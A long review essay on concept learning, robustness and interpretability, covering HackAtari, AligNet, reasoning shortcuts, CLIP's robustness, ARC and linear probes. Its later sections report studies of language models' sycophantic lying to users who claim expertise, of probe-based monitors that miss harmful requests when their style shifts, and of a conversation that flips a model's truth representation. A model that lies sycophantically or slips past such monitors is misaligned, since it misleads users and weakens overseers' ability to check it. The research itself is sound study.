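In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on classic Atari games, many of them simplifications. In one, the Pong opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. In another, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. About 130 people practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. Their scores rose in 13 of the games. The agents, which had learned each game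 by trial and error from its score, mostly scored lower on the variations. Even IMPALA, the steadiest of the agents that work directly from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

Object-centred agents coped better, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large losses in all of them. An agent that tracks the ball and the opponent separately can still base its moves on the wrong one. The agents were insensitive to changes in colour, as expected, because they work from lists of objects. The best of them, SCoBots, chooses moves with a decision tree and lost less than 30% of its score in nine games.

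The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. Blüml and colleagues chose variations that most agents had already done badly on, so the figures overstate how often a random change would make them fail. The human players also had up to half an hour of practice before the variation and could keep learning during it, while the agents could not. But that doesn't explain why the agents should find it harder to cross a road when the traffic stops. These agents each learned a single game from scratch, and a general-purpose model with broader training might not make the same mistakes.

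The Pong agents also show that explanations can mislead. Maps of the pixels that influence their moves highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play. Researchers had to hide the opponent or change its behaviour to discover that the agents relied on it.

### Learning what people find similar

A network can also learn from human judgements about which things belong together. In an odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that fits least well. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such choices to reorganise the representations of several vision networks. Their method, AligNet, has four steps:

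1. Adjust the representation of a large vision network, the teacher, until its similarities predict human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects, including how uncertain people are.
2. Use the teacher to sort a much larger set of photographs into broad clusters.
3. Draw many sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and have the teacher estimate the odd one out.
4. Train another network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's estimates, with a penalty for straying too far from its original weights.

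The estimates are probabilities. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of pictures i and j, the probability that the third picture, k, is the odd one out is, apart from a scaling factor,

exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the three possible answers get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student learns both which picture to choose and how close the decision was.

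The training changed the networks' broad categories most. Before training, one network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, which share their colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals. On odd-one-out questions across broad categories, the original networks agreed with the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The retrained networks agreed with it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual people did (62%).

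The retrained networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests with one labelled example per class. They improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, where each class contains different subgroups in training and testing, such as different breeds of dog. Every network also became more accurate on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points.

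This is some of the strongest evidence that a more human-like organisation makes a model robust, because Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the same networks before and after the change. However, some of the gain may come from the general knowledge of the powerful teacher model that the students learned from, and not from the human choices. The results also provide little evidence about interpretability. The coordinates still have no names, and a person still cannot read off why the network chose "lizard". Muttenthaler and colleagues add that similarity depends on context, that people and cultures differ, and that human judgement has flaws we may not want a technical system to copy.

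Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that vision models whose representations match people's very closely or very little learn better from a few examples than models in between. A human-like representation is therefore not the only route to learning from little data. If the same U-shaped pattern holds as a single model changes, moving a very unhuman model slightly towards human judgement could make it worse before further movement makes it better. The gains from AligNet don't contradict this, because its training moved the networks a long way towards human judgement, and they did not improve in eight of the 40 one-example tests.

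### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model's concepts can also be neatly separated and still not match their names. This problem is best known from neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network detects concepts and a prewritten logical rule derives the answer from them. Training often supplies only the final answers, on the assumption that the network must detect the right concepts to satisfy the rule. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed why this assumption fails. They call it a reasoning shortcut when a model answers accurately using concepts with unintended meanings.

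For example, suppose a model must classify whether two birds, each with red or black wings, have wings of the same colour. A detector gives each bird a "red wings" score of 1 or 0, and a rule outputs "yes" if the two scores are equal. Now suppose the detector has learned the concept backwards, so it gives red wings 0 and black wings 1. The developers later reuse the detector to check whether both birds have red wings, with a rule that outputs "yes" if both scores are 1.

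| Left bird | Right bird | "Red wings" scores | Do the wings match? | Are both birds red-winged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0, 0 | Yes (right) | No (wrong) |
| Red | Black | 0, 1 | No (right) | No (right) |
| Black | Red | 1, 0 | No (right) | No (right) |
| Black | Black | 1, 1 | Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) |

The model answers the first question perfectly, even though every score is wrong. If the four cases are equally common, its accuracy on the second question is 50%. More training on the first question would not help, because exchanging "red" and "black" leaves every correct answer to that question the same. The second question treats the two colours differently, so exchanging them changes some of its correct answers.

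As in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, the problem arises because two different representations fit the training data equally well. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. In its example, a model learning digits from addition problems swaps 1 and 2 but still gets every training sum right.

In the bird example, either one labelled photograph of a red-winged bird or training on both questions would rule out the reversed detector. Having the model redraw the birds from its scores would not, because a decoder can learn that 0 means red. Real tasks have many concepts that a model could swap, and labelling one may leave the others ambiguous. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both redrawing and concept labels, and links shortcuts to poor performance out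 of distribution.

Training on labels for every concept protects concept bottleneck models from a complete reversal, but models that find their own concepts lack this protection. Concept bottleneck models also learn the rule, which creates more ways for the concepts to take on mistaken meanings. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which training would recover both the intended concepts and the intended rule. In their experiments, existing methods often failed to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

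Retraining the second stage on the new question can also hide the mistake. The second stage can learn to answer "yes" when both "red wings" scores are 0, which brings accuracy back to 100% while the detector is still reversed. A person who then corrects a red-winged bird's score from 0 to 1 will change the answer from right to wrong.

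## Do models trained on broad data already share concepts across domains?

In the last example, a second question was enough to rule out the reversed "red wings" detector, without anyone labelling a wing. The case for not building concepts into a model's design extends this argument to many tasks and domains. Each one added to the training data rules out some representations that would otherwise have worked, and those that remain may be the ones based on concepts that hold in every domain. If so, broad data would produce both shared concepts and robustness, without anyone having to specify concepts by hand, as with lists of bird attributes.

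Shared concepts do seem to arise without anyone building them in. It is much less clear that they are what makes the models robust.

### The same features in several languages

Each language is a domain with its own words and often its own script, so a feature that responds to the same idea in several languages is good evidence that the model represents the idea separately from the words for it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages and traced which internal features led to the answer. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. Together they activated features for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

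The overlap was incomplete. Of the 27 features the researchers had classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages compared (English, French and Chinese). Only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagram of every answer.

The researchers also tested whether the shared features affect the output. In the prompt for each language, they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. This shows that the model uses the features, which a probe could not show, although the researchers had to amplify the substituted features to about six times their normal strength.

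Languages shared features most in the middle layers of the network, while the first and last layers were more language-specific. Anthropic also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. However, English remained the default output language, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

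Other models show a similar pattern. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym study with Llama 3.1 8B and found separate neurons for the prompt's language and the word's meaning. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find grammatical concepts that very different languages share.

Models can develop multilingual representations without translating everything into English, which dominates most training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and the model's middle layers still became multilingual. *The Same But Different* (2024) compared separate models trained on English and on Chinese. For a task with the same structure in both languages,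 the two models had developed the same circuit, though neither could have learned it from the other language.

Sharing has limits. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how five families of models make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages. The models used more similar parts of the network for languages that change the verb's ending than for languages that don't. English changes the ending mainly in the third person singular ("she walks"), and it resembled the first group only in those cases. The models therefore seem to share mechanisms where languages require the same operation, rather than having one mechanism for all grammar.

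These studies suggest that recognition can transfer between languages without special design, but they did not measure robustness. Anthropic suggests that Claude could learn something in one language and apply it in another, but finding a shared "largeness" feature doesn't show that Claude can do this or that the feature remains reliable on unfamiliar text.

### Do separate models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that separate networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A single network that processes many languages can save capacity by reusing its parts, but separate networks have no such reason to be alike. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

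Their main evidence comes from comparing networks trained on images with networks trained on text. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption with a language model. The score is the average proportion of the ten that appear in both lists.

Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. But the best match between a language model and a vision model scored only 0.16, meaning that the two shared an average of 1.6 of each picture's ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 pictures, chance alone would give about 0.1 shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

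Their explanation starts with the argument that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. They add that bigger networks should get closer to the best representation, and that a bias towards simple solutions should steer them to similar ones. For an idealised world, they also give a proof. It concerns networks that learn to distinguish things that occur together from random pairs. After ideal training, the similarity of two things a and b is

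log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding them close together. If cardinals and snow occur together twice as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description. Cardinals and snow must then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so networks trained on either will learn the same similarities.

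Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture could hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also expect their argument to fail for systems built for one narrow task, which may do better with shortcuts.

### How much of the convergence is real?

Later work has weakened the evidence for a single shared representation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two unrelated networks can look similar just because they are large. With many dimensions and few samples, even random numbers line up to some extent. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

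Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched their pictures, and measuring how high the similarity scores still were. They then measured the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. When they measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall geometry, the correction reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. When they used shared neighbours instead, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in the distances between them.

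Even this agreement may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other car, because there is no closer match. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

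Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed on 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections. Vision and language models also still agreed when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten pictures. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but organise the members of a category differently. More detailed captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Recent language models also no longer follow the upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported, at least when ability is measured by reasoning tests.

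Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. Two models that agree on every distance must agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours and still differ on distances. Matching ten neighbours in 15 million is also stricter than matching ten in a thousand. The researchers found that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with the size of the language model after correction. It is therefore still an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

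*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for global convergence in a different way, using the shortest set of links that connects all the pictures. But about 88% of the links that Shi and colleagues found in both a vision and a language model joined a picture to its nearest neighbour, so this measure largely repeats the local one.

Some similarity between networks doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of how similar networks' representations are, while trained models scored 0.612. Network size can inflate CKA, so the exact figures may mislead, but a high score clearly doesn't prove that two networks have learned the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on related philosophical grounds that similar structure doesn't settle what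 the structure represents without an account of how the system uses it. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it accepts that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

All these measures test for transferable concepts only indirectly. Suppose two models both record a bird's wing colour and pose perfectly, but the first gives colour ten times as much weight as pose and the second does the reverse. The nearest neighbours of a flying red-winged bird will be red-winged birds in the first model and flying birds in the second. These two sets barely overlap, yet a probe could read both concepts from either model. Models that share concepts can therefore score low. Two models could also score high because both place cardinals close together, even if neither has a separate direction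 for red wings.

### Would the shared concepts be human ones?

Even if models converge on the same concepts, people may not have words for them. But under the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, many different minds and machines will settle on the same abstractions, and these are the concepts people ordinarily use. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that keeps only what matters for predicting things far away from it. For example, to predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer can treat the star as a point with a mass and ignore everything else about it. The same summary works for every other distant object.

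One neuron in CLIP, for example, responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", although nobody explicitly trained the network to connect the three.

One weak point of the hypothesis is that useful summaries depend on experience and purpose. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, though they would soon acquire one in a snowy place. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that a modern sailor would find hard to follow. A weaker version of the hypothesis allows for this by proposing a limited set of useful abstractions instead of a unique one. That would still help interpretability, but a person would have to work out which human concepts match the model's.

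Another problem is that features can predict well without being meaningful to people. Image classifiers often rely more on texture than on shape. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that the only useful evidence left was faint patterns that people cannot interpret. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs well. The patterns also worked for networks of different designs, so those networks had features in common that people do not share.

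Defenders of the hypothesis may be right that such networks are too limited, or were trained only on still images, and that stronger models will have more human-like concepts. But the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute if every unfamiliar concept counts as a sign that a model either is weak or has advanced beyond human understanding.

### What made CLIP robust?

The rival view's claim about robustness has better evidence. CLIP handled natural changes in data, such as new photographs, sketches and objects seen from odd angles, much better than earlier models. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, most earlier models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy and CLIP lost about six.

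CLIP learned from captions, which are full of human concepts, so it would be natural to credit the language. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this explanation against four others. They needed to separate robustness from accuracy, because a model that is better on ordinary images usually does better on shifted ones too. They therefore used a measure called effective robustness:

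effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy expected from the score on ordinary images

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to standard ImageNet models. If standard models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on the first and 69% on the second has an effective robustness of six points.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
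|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Train on random subsets of the same data | Accuracy changes, but effective robustness does not |
| Captions in training | Use captions or class labels with the same images | No difference in effective robustness |
| Text prompts in testing | Vary the wording in over a hundred experiments | No gain except at the cost of accuracy |
| The contrastive training method | Use similar methods on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
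| The mix of images | Replace ImageNet with more varied photographs | Effective robustness rises |

In the most informative test, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual class labels. On most of the distribution shifts, the two sets were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than the original CLIP.

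They then tried to get CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They first trained a network on about 15 million varied Flickr photographs, without the captions. Then they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 11% of photographs with exactly one match, and used the matches as ordinary labels. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP trained on the same photographs with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both networks kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests.

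Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its images. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use varied images from the web without labelling each one. This is strong evidence that training on human concepts, at least in the form of captions, doesn't by itself make a model robust.

Varied training data might make models more robust by producing shared concepts, so the benefit of varied data doesn't show that shared concepts are irrelevant. If robins appear against sky, lawns and snow, and in paintings as well as photographs, no background predicts "robin" as reliably as a red breast does. A model trained on these images might then rely on the breast instead of the background, which is what Koh and colleagues hoped to achieve by sharing concepts among species.

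Part of CLIP's advantage in robustness may come from training on images like those in the tests, rather than from an ability to carry concepts into unfamiliar domains. A large collection of web images probably includes sketches and paintings, so sketches may not be a new domain for a model trained on it. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that fits this explanation. When researchers measured robustness relative to a collection of Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet, CLIP was not significantly more robust than the other models.

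### Do robust models contain more concepts?

If varied data made models robust by giving them more concepts, robust models should contain more concepts. Crabbé and colleagues checked whether they did in 39 models, including robust versions of CLIP, versions trained further on ImageNet, and models with little robustness.

They used 63,305 images illustrating 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "flower", "pink" and "swirly". For each model, they took the directions in its last layer that the classifier uses, and tested whether each direction could separate images with a concept from images without it. They counted a concept as present if a direction scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on average precision, a standard measure of how well a ranking puts the correct images first.

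The robust CLIP models contained more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet labels. But so did some of the models trained on the captioned ImageNet photographs, and those models were not robust. The number of concepts also varied with the type of text in the captions. Crabbé and colleagues therefore suspect that language adds concepts to a model without adding robustness.

Many of the robust models, but none of the non-robust ones, had outlier features, a few activations far larger than the rest. These features are much harder to interpret. They don't necessarily cause robustness; Crabbé and colleagues suggest that both result from large and varied training data.

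The CLIP models also mixed concepts together. Each direction encoded between three and 16 concepts on average, depending on the model, and most models averaged more than ten. In two of OpenAI's models, the most important direction responded to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" textures. These textures are related, but a direction that encodes a dozen unrelated concepts is difficult to name. CLIP therefore shows that a model can be robust but hard to interpret.

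Counting concepts is still a crude test of whether they matter, because a classifier could have directions for a thousand concepts yet base its decisions on the background. A better experiment would keep the training data fixed and change only the concepts. AligNet, which reorganised networks around human judgements of similarity, came closer to this and improved robustness, though its teacher model may have contributed some of the gain.

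### Methods designed for new domains

If shared concepts were the key to robustness, looking for them directly should help. Many methods train on several known domains and look for features that work the same way in all of them. One approach penalises a network if its activations reveal which domain an image came from.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared domain generalization methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. They tested and tuned every method under the same conditions, and none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Much of the progress reported in earlier studies may therefore have come from comparisons with weak baselines.

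Wiles and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2021, with 19 methods and more than 85,000 trained models. Two techniques that add variety to the training data often gave large gains: training on other data first, and altering the training images, for example by changing their colours. But no method was best across all the datasets and kinds of shift.

These results suggest that varied data matter more than special methods. They are weaker evidence about named concepts, because most of the methods look for unnamed features. Any method is also limited in what it can learn from a few domains. For example, if every training domain shows robins against the sky, the sky looks like a transferable feature.

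### Can models now reason with abstract concepts?

The ARC tests are meant to measure the kind of abstraction that Mitchell considered essential to robust intelligence. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

General-purpose models have improved quickly on these puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o, released earlier that year, had scored about 5%. The tested version of o3 had trained on some of ARC's public puzzles, but the test puzzles were new to it. These results are strong evidence that models trained on broad data can handle some new abstract problems.

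You can't tell from a correct answer which concept a model used. Beger and colleagues studied this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) using ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles in groups that each test one concept, such as "inside and outside", in many forms. They asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer, then judged whether the rule used the concept that the puzzle's designers intended.

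When the grids were in text form, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts more often than people's did. Suppose the correct rule is to keep the tallest shape, and the tallest shape in every example also has the most squares. "Keep the shape with the most squares" fits all the examples and may solve the puzzle, but it will fail when a short, wide shape has more squares than a tall, thin one. This is a shortcut in reasoning, similar to the reversed wing detector.

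When the models saw the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules still captured the intended concept. The models often failed to apply a rule they had stated correctly. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in images. These were 2025 models, so the proportion of shortcuts may have changed. A model's stated rule also may not describe how it produced its answer.

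Another way to test a concept is to ask a model several close variants of the same question and see whether it applies the concept consistently. A model that does well on single questions will usually score lower when it has to get every variant right.

The drop may come from random errors, which would not count against transfer. A model that got 3% of its answers wrong at random would get all five variants right on only about 86% of questions (0.97⁵), even if it had no trouble with any particular concept. But if the errors cluster on certain variants, they do count against transfer, because the model's version of the concept fails in settings where a person's would not.

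## Does a concept found inside a language model keep its meaning elsewhere?

Researchers can test a language model's concepts by asking it several variants of one question and comparing its answers. They can also train a probe to detect a concept from the model's activations on one kind of text, then check whether the probe detects the same concept in another kind.

Both claims depend on whether a concept keeps its meaning in new texts. For interpretability, a direction labelled "harmful request" misleads people if it responds to something else in texts the labeller never looked at. For robustness, a monitor that reads this direction will miss harmful requests if the direction stops responding to them when their style changes. The test is weaker evidence about the robustness of the model itself, because the model may handle the new texts well by using other directions.

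### Two reasons why probes fail

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a probe trained to detect a concept in one domain may fail in another. The first is a spurious correlation. If most harmful requests in the training data are framed as role-play and most harmless ones are direct questions, a probe for harmfulness can score well by detecting role-play. The second is that the model may encode the concept differently in different domains. Harmfulness might lie along one direction in direct questions and another in role-play, so even a flawless probe for direct questions would do badly on role-play.

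These causes need different remedies. Looking for a single direction that works equally well in every domain can remove a spurious correlation, but it also discards any part of the concept specific to one domain.

Karlekar and colleagues' method, CARE, learns a shared direction for all domains plus a remainder for each. For an activation h from domain z, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

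σ(w₀·h + r_z·h + b)

Here w₀ is the shared direction, r_z is the remainder for domain z, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Both w₀ and r_z have length 1. Training fits a raw direction for each domain and subtracts the part along w₀, so r_z is at right angles to w₀ and cannot duplicate it.

Suppose the shared direction is (1, 0), and the raw directions are (0.6, 0.8) for direct questions and (0.6, −0.8) for role-play. Subtracting the shared part and rescaling gives remainders of (0, 1) and (0, −1). If b is zero, an activation of (2, 1) scores 2 on the shared direction alone. Adding the remainder's score gives 3 for a direct question and 1 for role-play. Someone who knows the domain can use this full sum, but a new domain has no remainder, so only the shared direction can be used there.

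Training minimises the error of the full sum, averaged over domains. One optional term trains each remainder to predict the concept on its own, and another penalises the shared direction for performing unevenly across domains. Karlekar and colleagues chose among these options using data that resembled the training data, so they did not tune the method to the shifts they tested.

### Reversing the training correlation

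In their clearest test, a probe classified the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Some subjects were simple, such as "The grandfather", and others included a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural ones had a relative clause. The researchers then removed or reversed this correlation in the test data. A probe that only detected relative clauses would be right about 95% of the time on data like the training data, 50% with no correlation, and 5% with the correlation reversed.

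They ran a similar test on harmful requests, where the misleading clue was whether the phrasing was direct or adversarial (such as role-play). The table shows each probe's accuracy on two small language models.

| Concept and model | Probe | Correlation as in training | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number, Ministral-3B | Ordinary | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
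| | CARE, shared direction | 99.0% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| | CARE, with remainder | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful request, Gemma-2B | Ordinary | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| | CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| | CARE, with remainder | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

On Ministral-3B, the ordinary probe had learned to detect relative clauses but had learned almost nothing about grammatical number. Three methods designed to find a single stable direction did no better, reaching at most 9.2% accuracy after the reversal. Yet the model's activations contained a direction for number that still mostly worked after the reversal.

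Adding the remainder brought accuracy back down to 6.1%, about what a relative-clause detector would score. The remainder had evidently captured the spurious clue, leaving less of it in the shared direction. This separation is useful, but it means a remainder does not necessarily show how the model encodes the concept in a particular domain.

Across all the tests, which also covered toxic statements, one of CARE's two versions was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of 30 comparisons. But CARE did not always solve the problem. With harmful requests and the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction was right only 44.5% or 51.5% of the time after the reversal, depending on the layer.

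It is also unclear why the shared direction works so well. Karlekar and colleagues flipped half the domain labels in the grammar task at random, which left the labels with no information about the domain. Accuracy after the reversal fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% on Ministral-3B, and it rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on GPT-2. They take this as a sign of stability. But if CARE does about as well without informative domain labels, comparing domains may not be what makes the direction robust. Another difference from the ordinary probe, such as fixing the length of the directions, could be responsible.

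The remainders have a clearer role when the encoding varies between domains. Karlekar and colleagues added an artificial concept to activations from GPT-2, so they knew how it was encoded. When the concept had conflicting directions in two domains, the best single direction was 57.7% accurate, compared with 96.4% for the best version of CARE. Giving each example the other domain's remainder then lowered accuracy sharply. This swap had almost no effect when the concept had the same direction in both domains.

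They also tested the directions for harmful requests on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset not used in training. Half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On Gemma-2B, the shared direction reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 64.7% or 67.9%, a lead of only three to four points. A better way of finding the direction can therefore make a probe much more transferable, but these probes were still wrong on at least a fifth of the new prompts.

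### Is there one direction for truth?

Truth is the most closely studied concept in this research. Most of the studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. From the fourth layer onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the original kind of statement, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. This could happen if the probes detect whether the things named in a sentence belong together, as Paris and France do in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers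 handled both forms well. Accuracy on the original kind of statement did not show which layers' probes would also work on negated ones. The choice of language model may matter too, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that it matters more than the choice of probe.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task often failed on others, and that the probes' directions for different tasks were at right angles to each other. It concluded that models have no universal direction for truth.

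Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a general direction may exist even if training on one task fails to find it. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any of the five worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

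- In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to match the stated opinion of a user who claims to be an expert.
- In expectation-inverted lying, a prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the user's expectations and counts as a lie.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well in each. The model therefore had a direction that worked in all of them, but data from any single domain wasn't enough to find it. When they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes, each was still accurate in its own domain but close to chance in the others. A probe trained on one kind of text probably combines general and domain-specific directions, and only the general part transfers.

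Their results also explain why the angle between two probes can mislead. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and differences between probes along the second kind have little effect on their readings. Ying and colleagues therefore compared probes u and v with

(u·Σv) / √[(u·Σu)(v·Σv)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the corrected similarity is 0.998. The probes give almost identical readings. Across pairs of datasets, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred,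 compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Right angles between probes are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate notions of truth, although the failures to transfer are real.

The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant also affects how it encodes truth. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works on a model may need retesting after further training.

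### What counts as one concept?

Because a concept is a property of the input, "is false" remains one concept however many directions a model uses to represent it.

Recognition transfers only if one fixed detector works in every domain. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all domains came close to this, but only for kinds of lying in its training data. If a detector needs a separate remainder for each domain, the model has one concept with several encodings. Such a detector is less useful because the person using it must know which domain a text belongs to and already have the remainder for that domain.

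In other cases the concept itself changes and only its name stays the same. In expectation-inverted lying, for example, a true statement counts as a lie, so a probe for falsehood should get the test backwards and score close to 0. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they were not simply tracking falsehood either. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which is the reversal expected from a change of concept.

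Sycophantic lying is different again, because an answer counts as a lie when it departs from the model's own earlier answer. A statement can be false without contradicting anything the model would otherwise say. Before researchers conclude that a "truth" probe failed to transfer, they need to check that the labels in the two datasets describe the same property.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

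The encoding can also change within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions with known answers to look for a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. A direction learned from ordinary questions reversed when a prompt included an "opposite day" announcement and examples of wrong answers. The direction may have represented the answer expected in context, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a more stable direction.

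That direction still reversed in longer conversations. One script portrayed the model as describing the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calling itself a god. The researchers replayed this script to Gemma, then tested how it represented right and wrong answers. Right answers still scored higher on general science questions, but wrong answers scored higher on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8% to zero.

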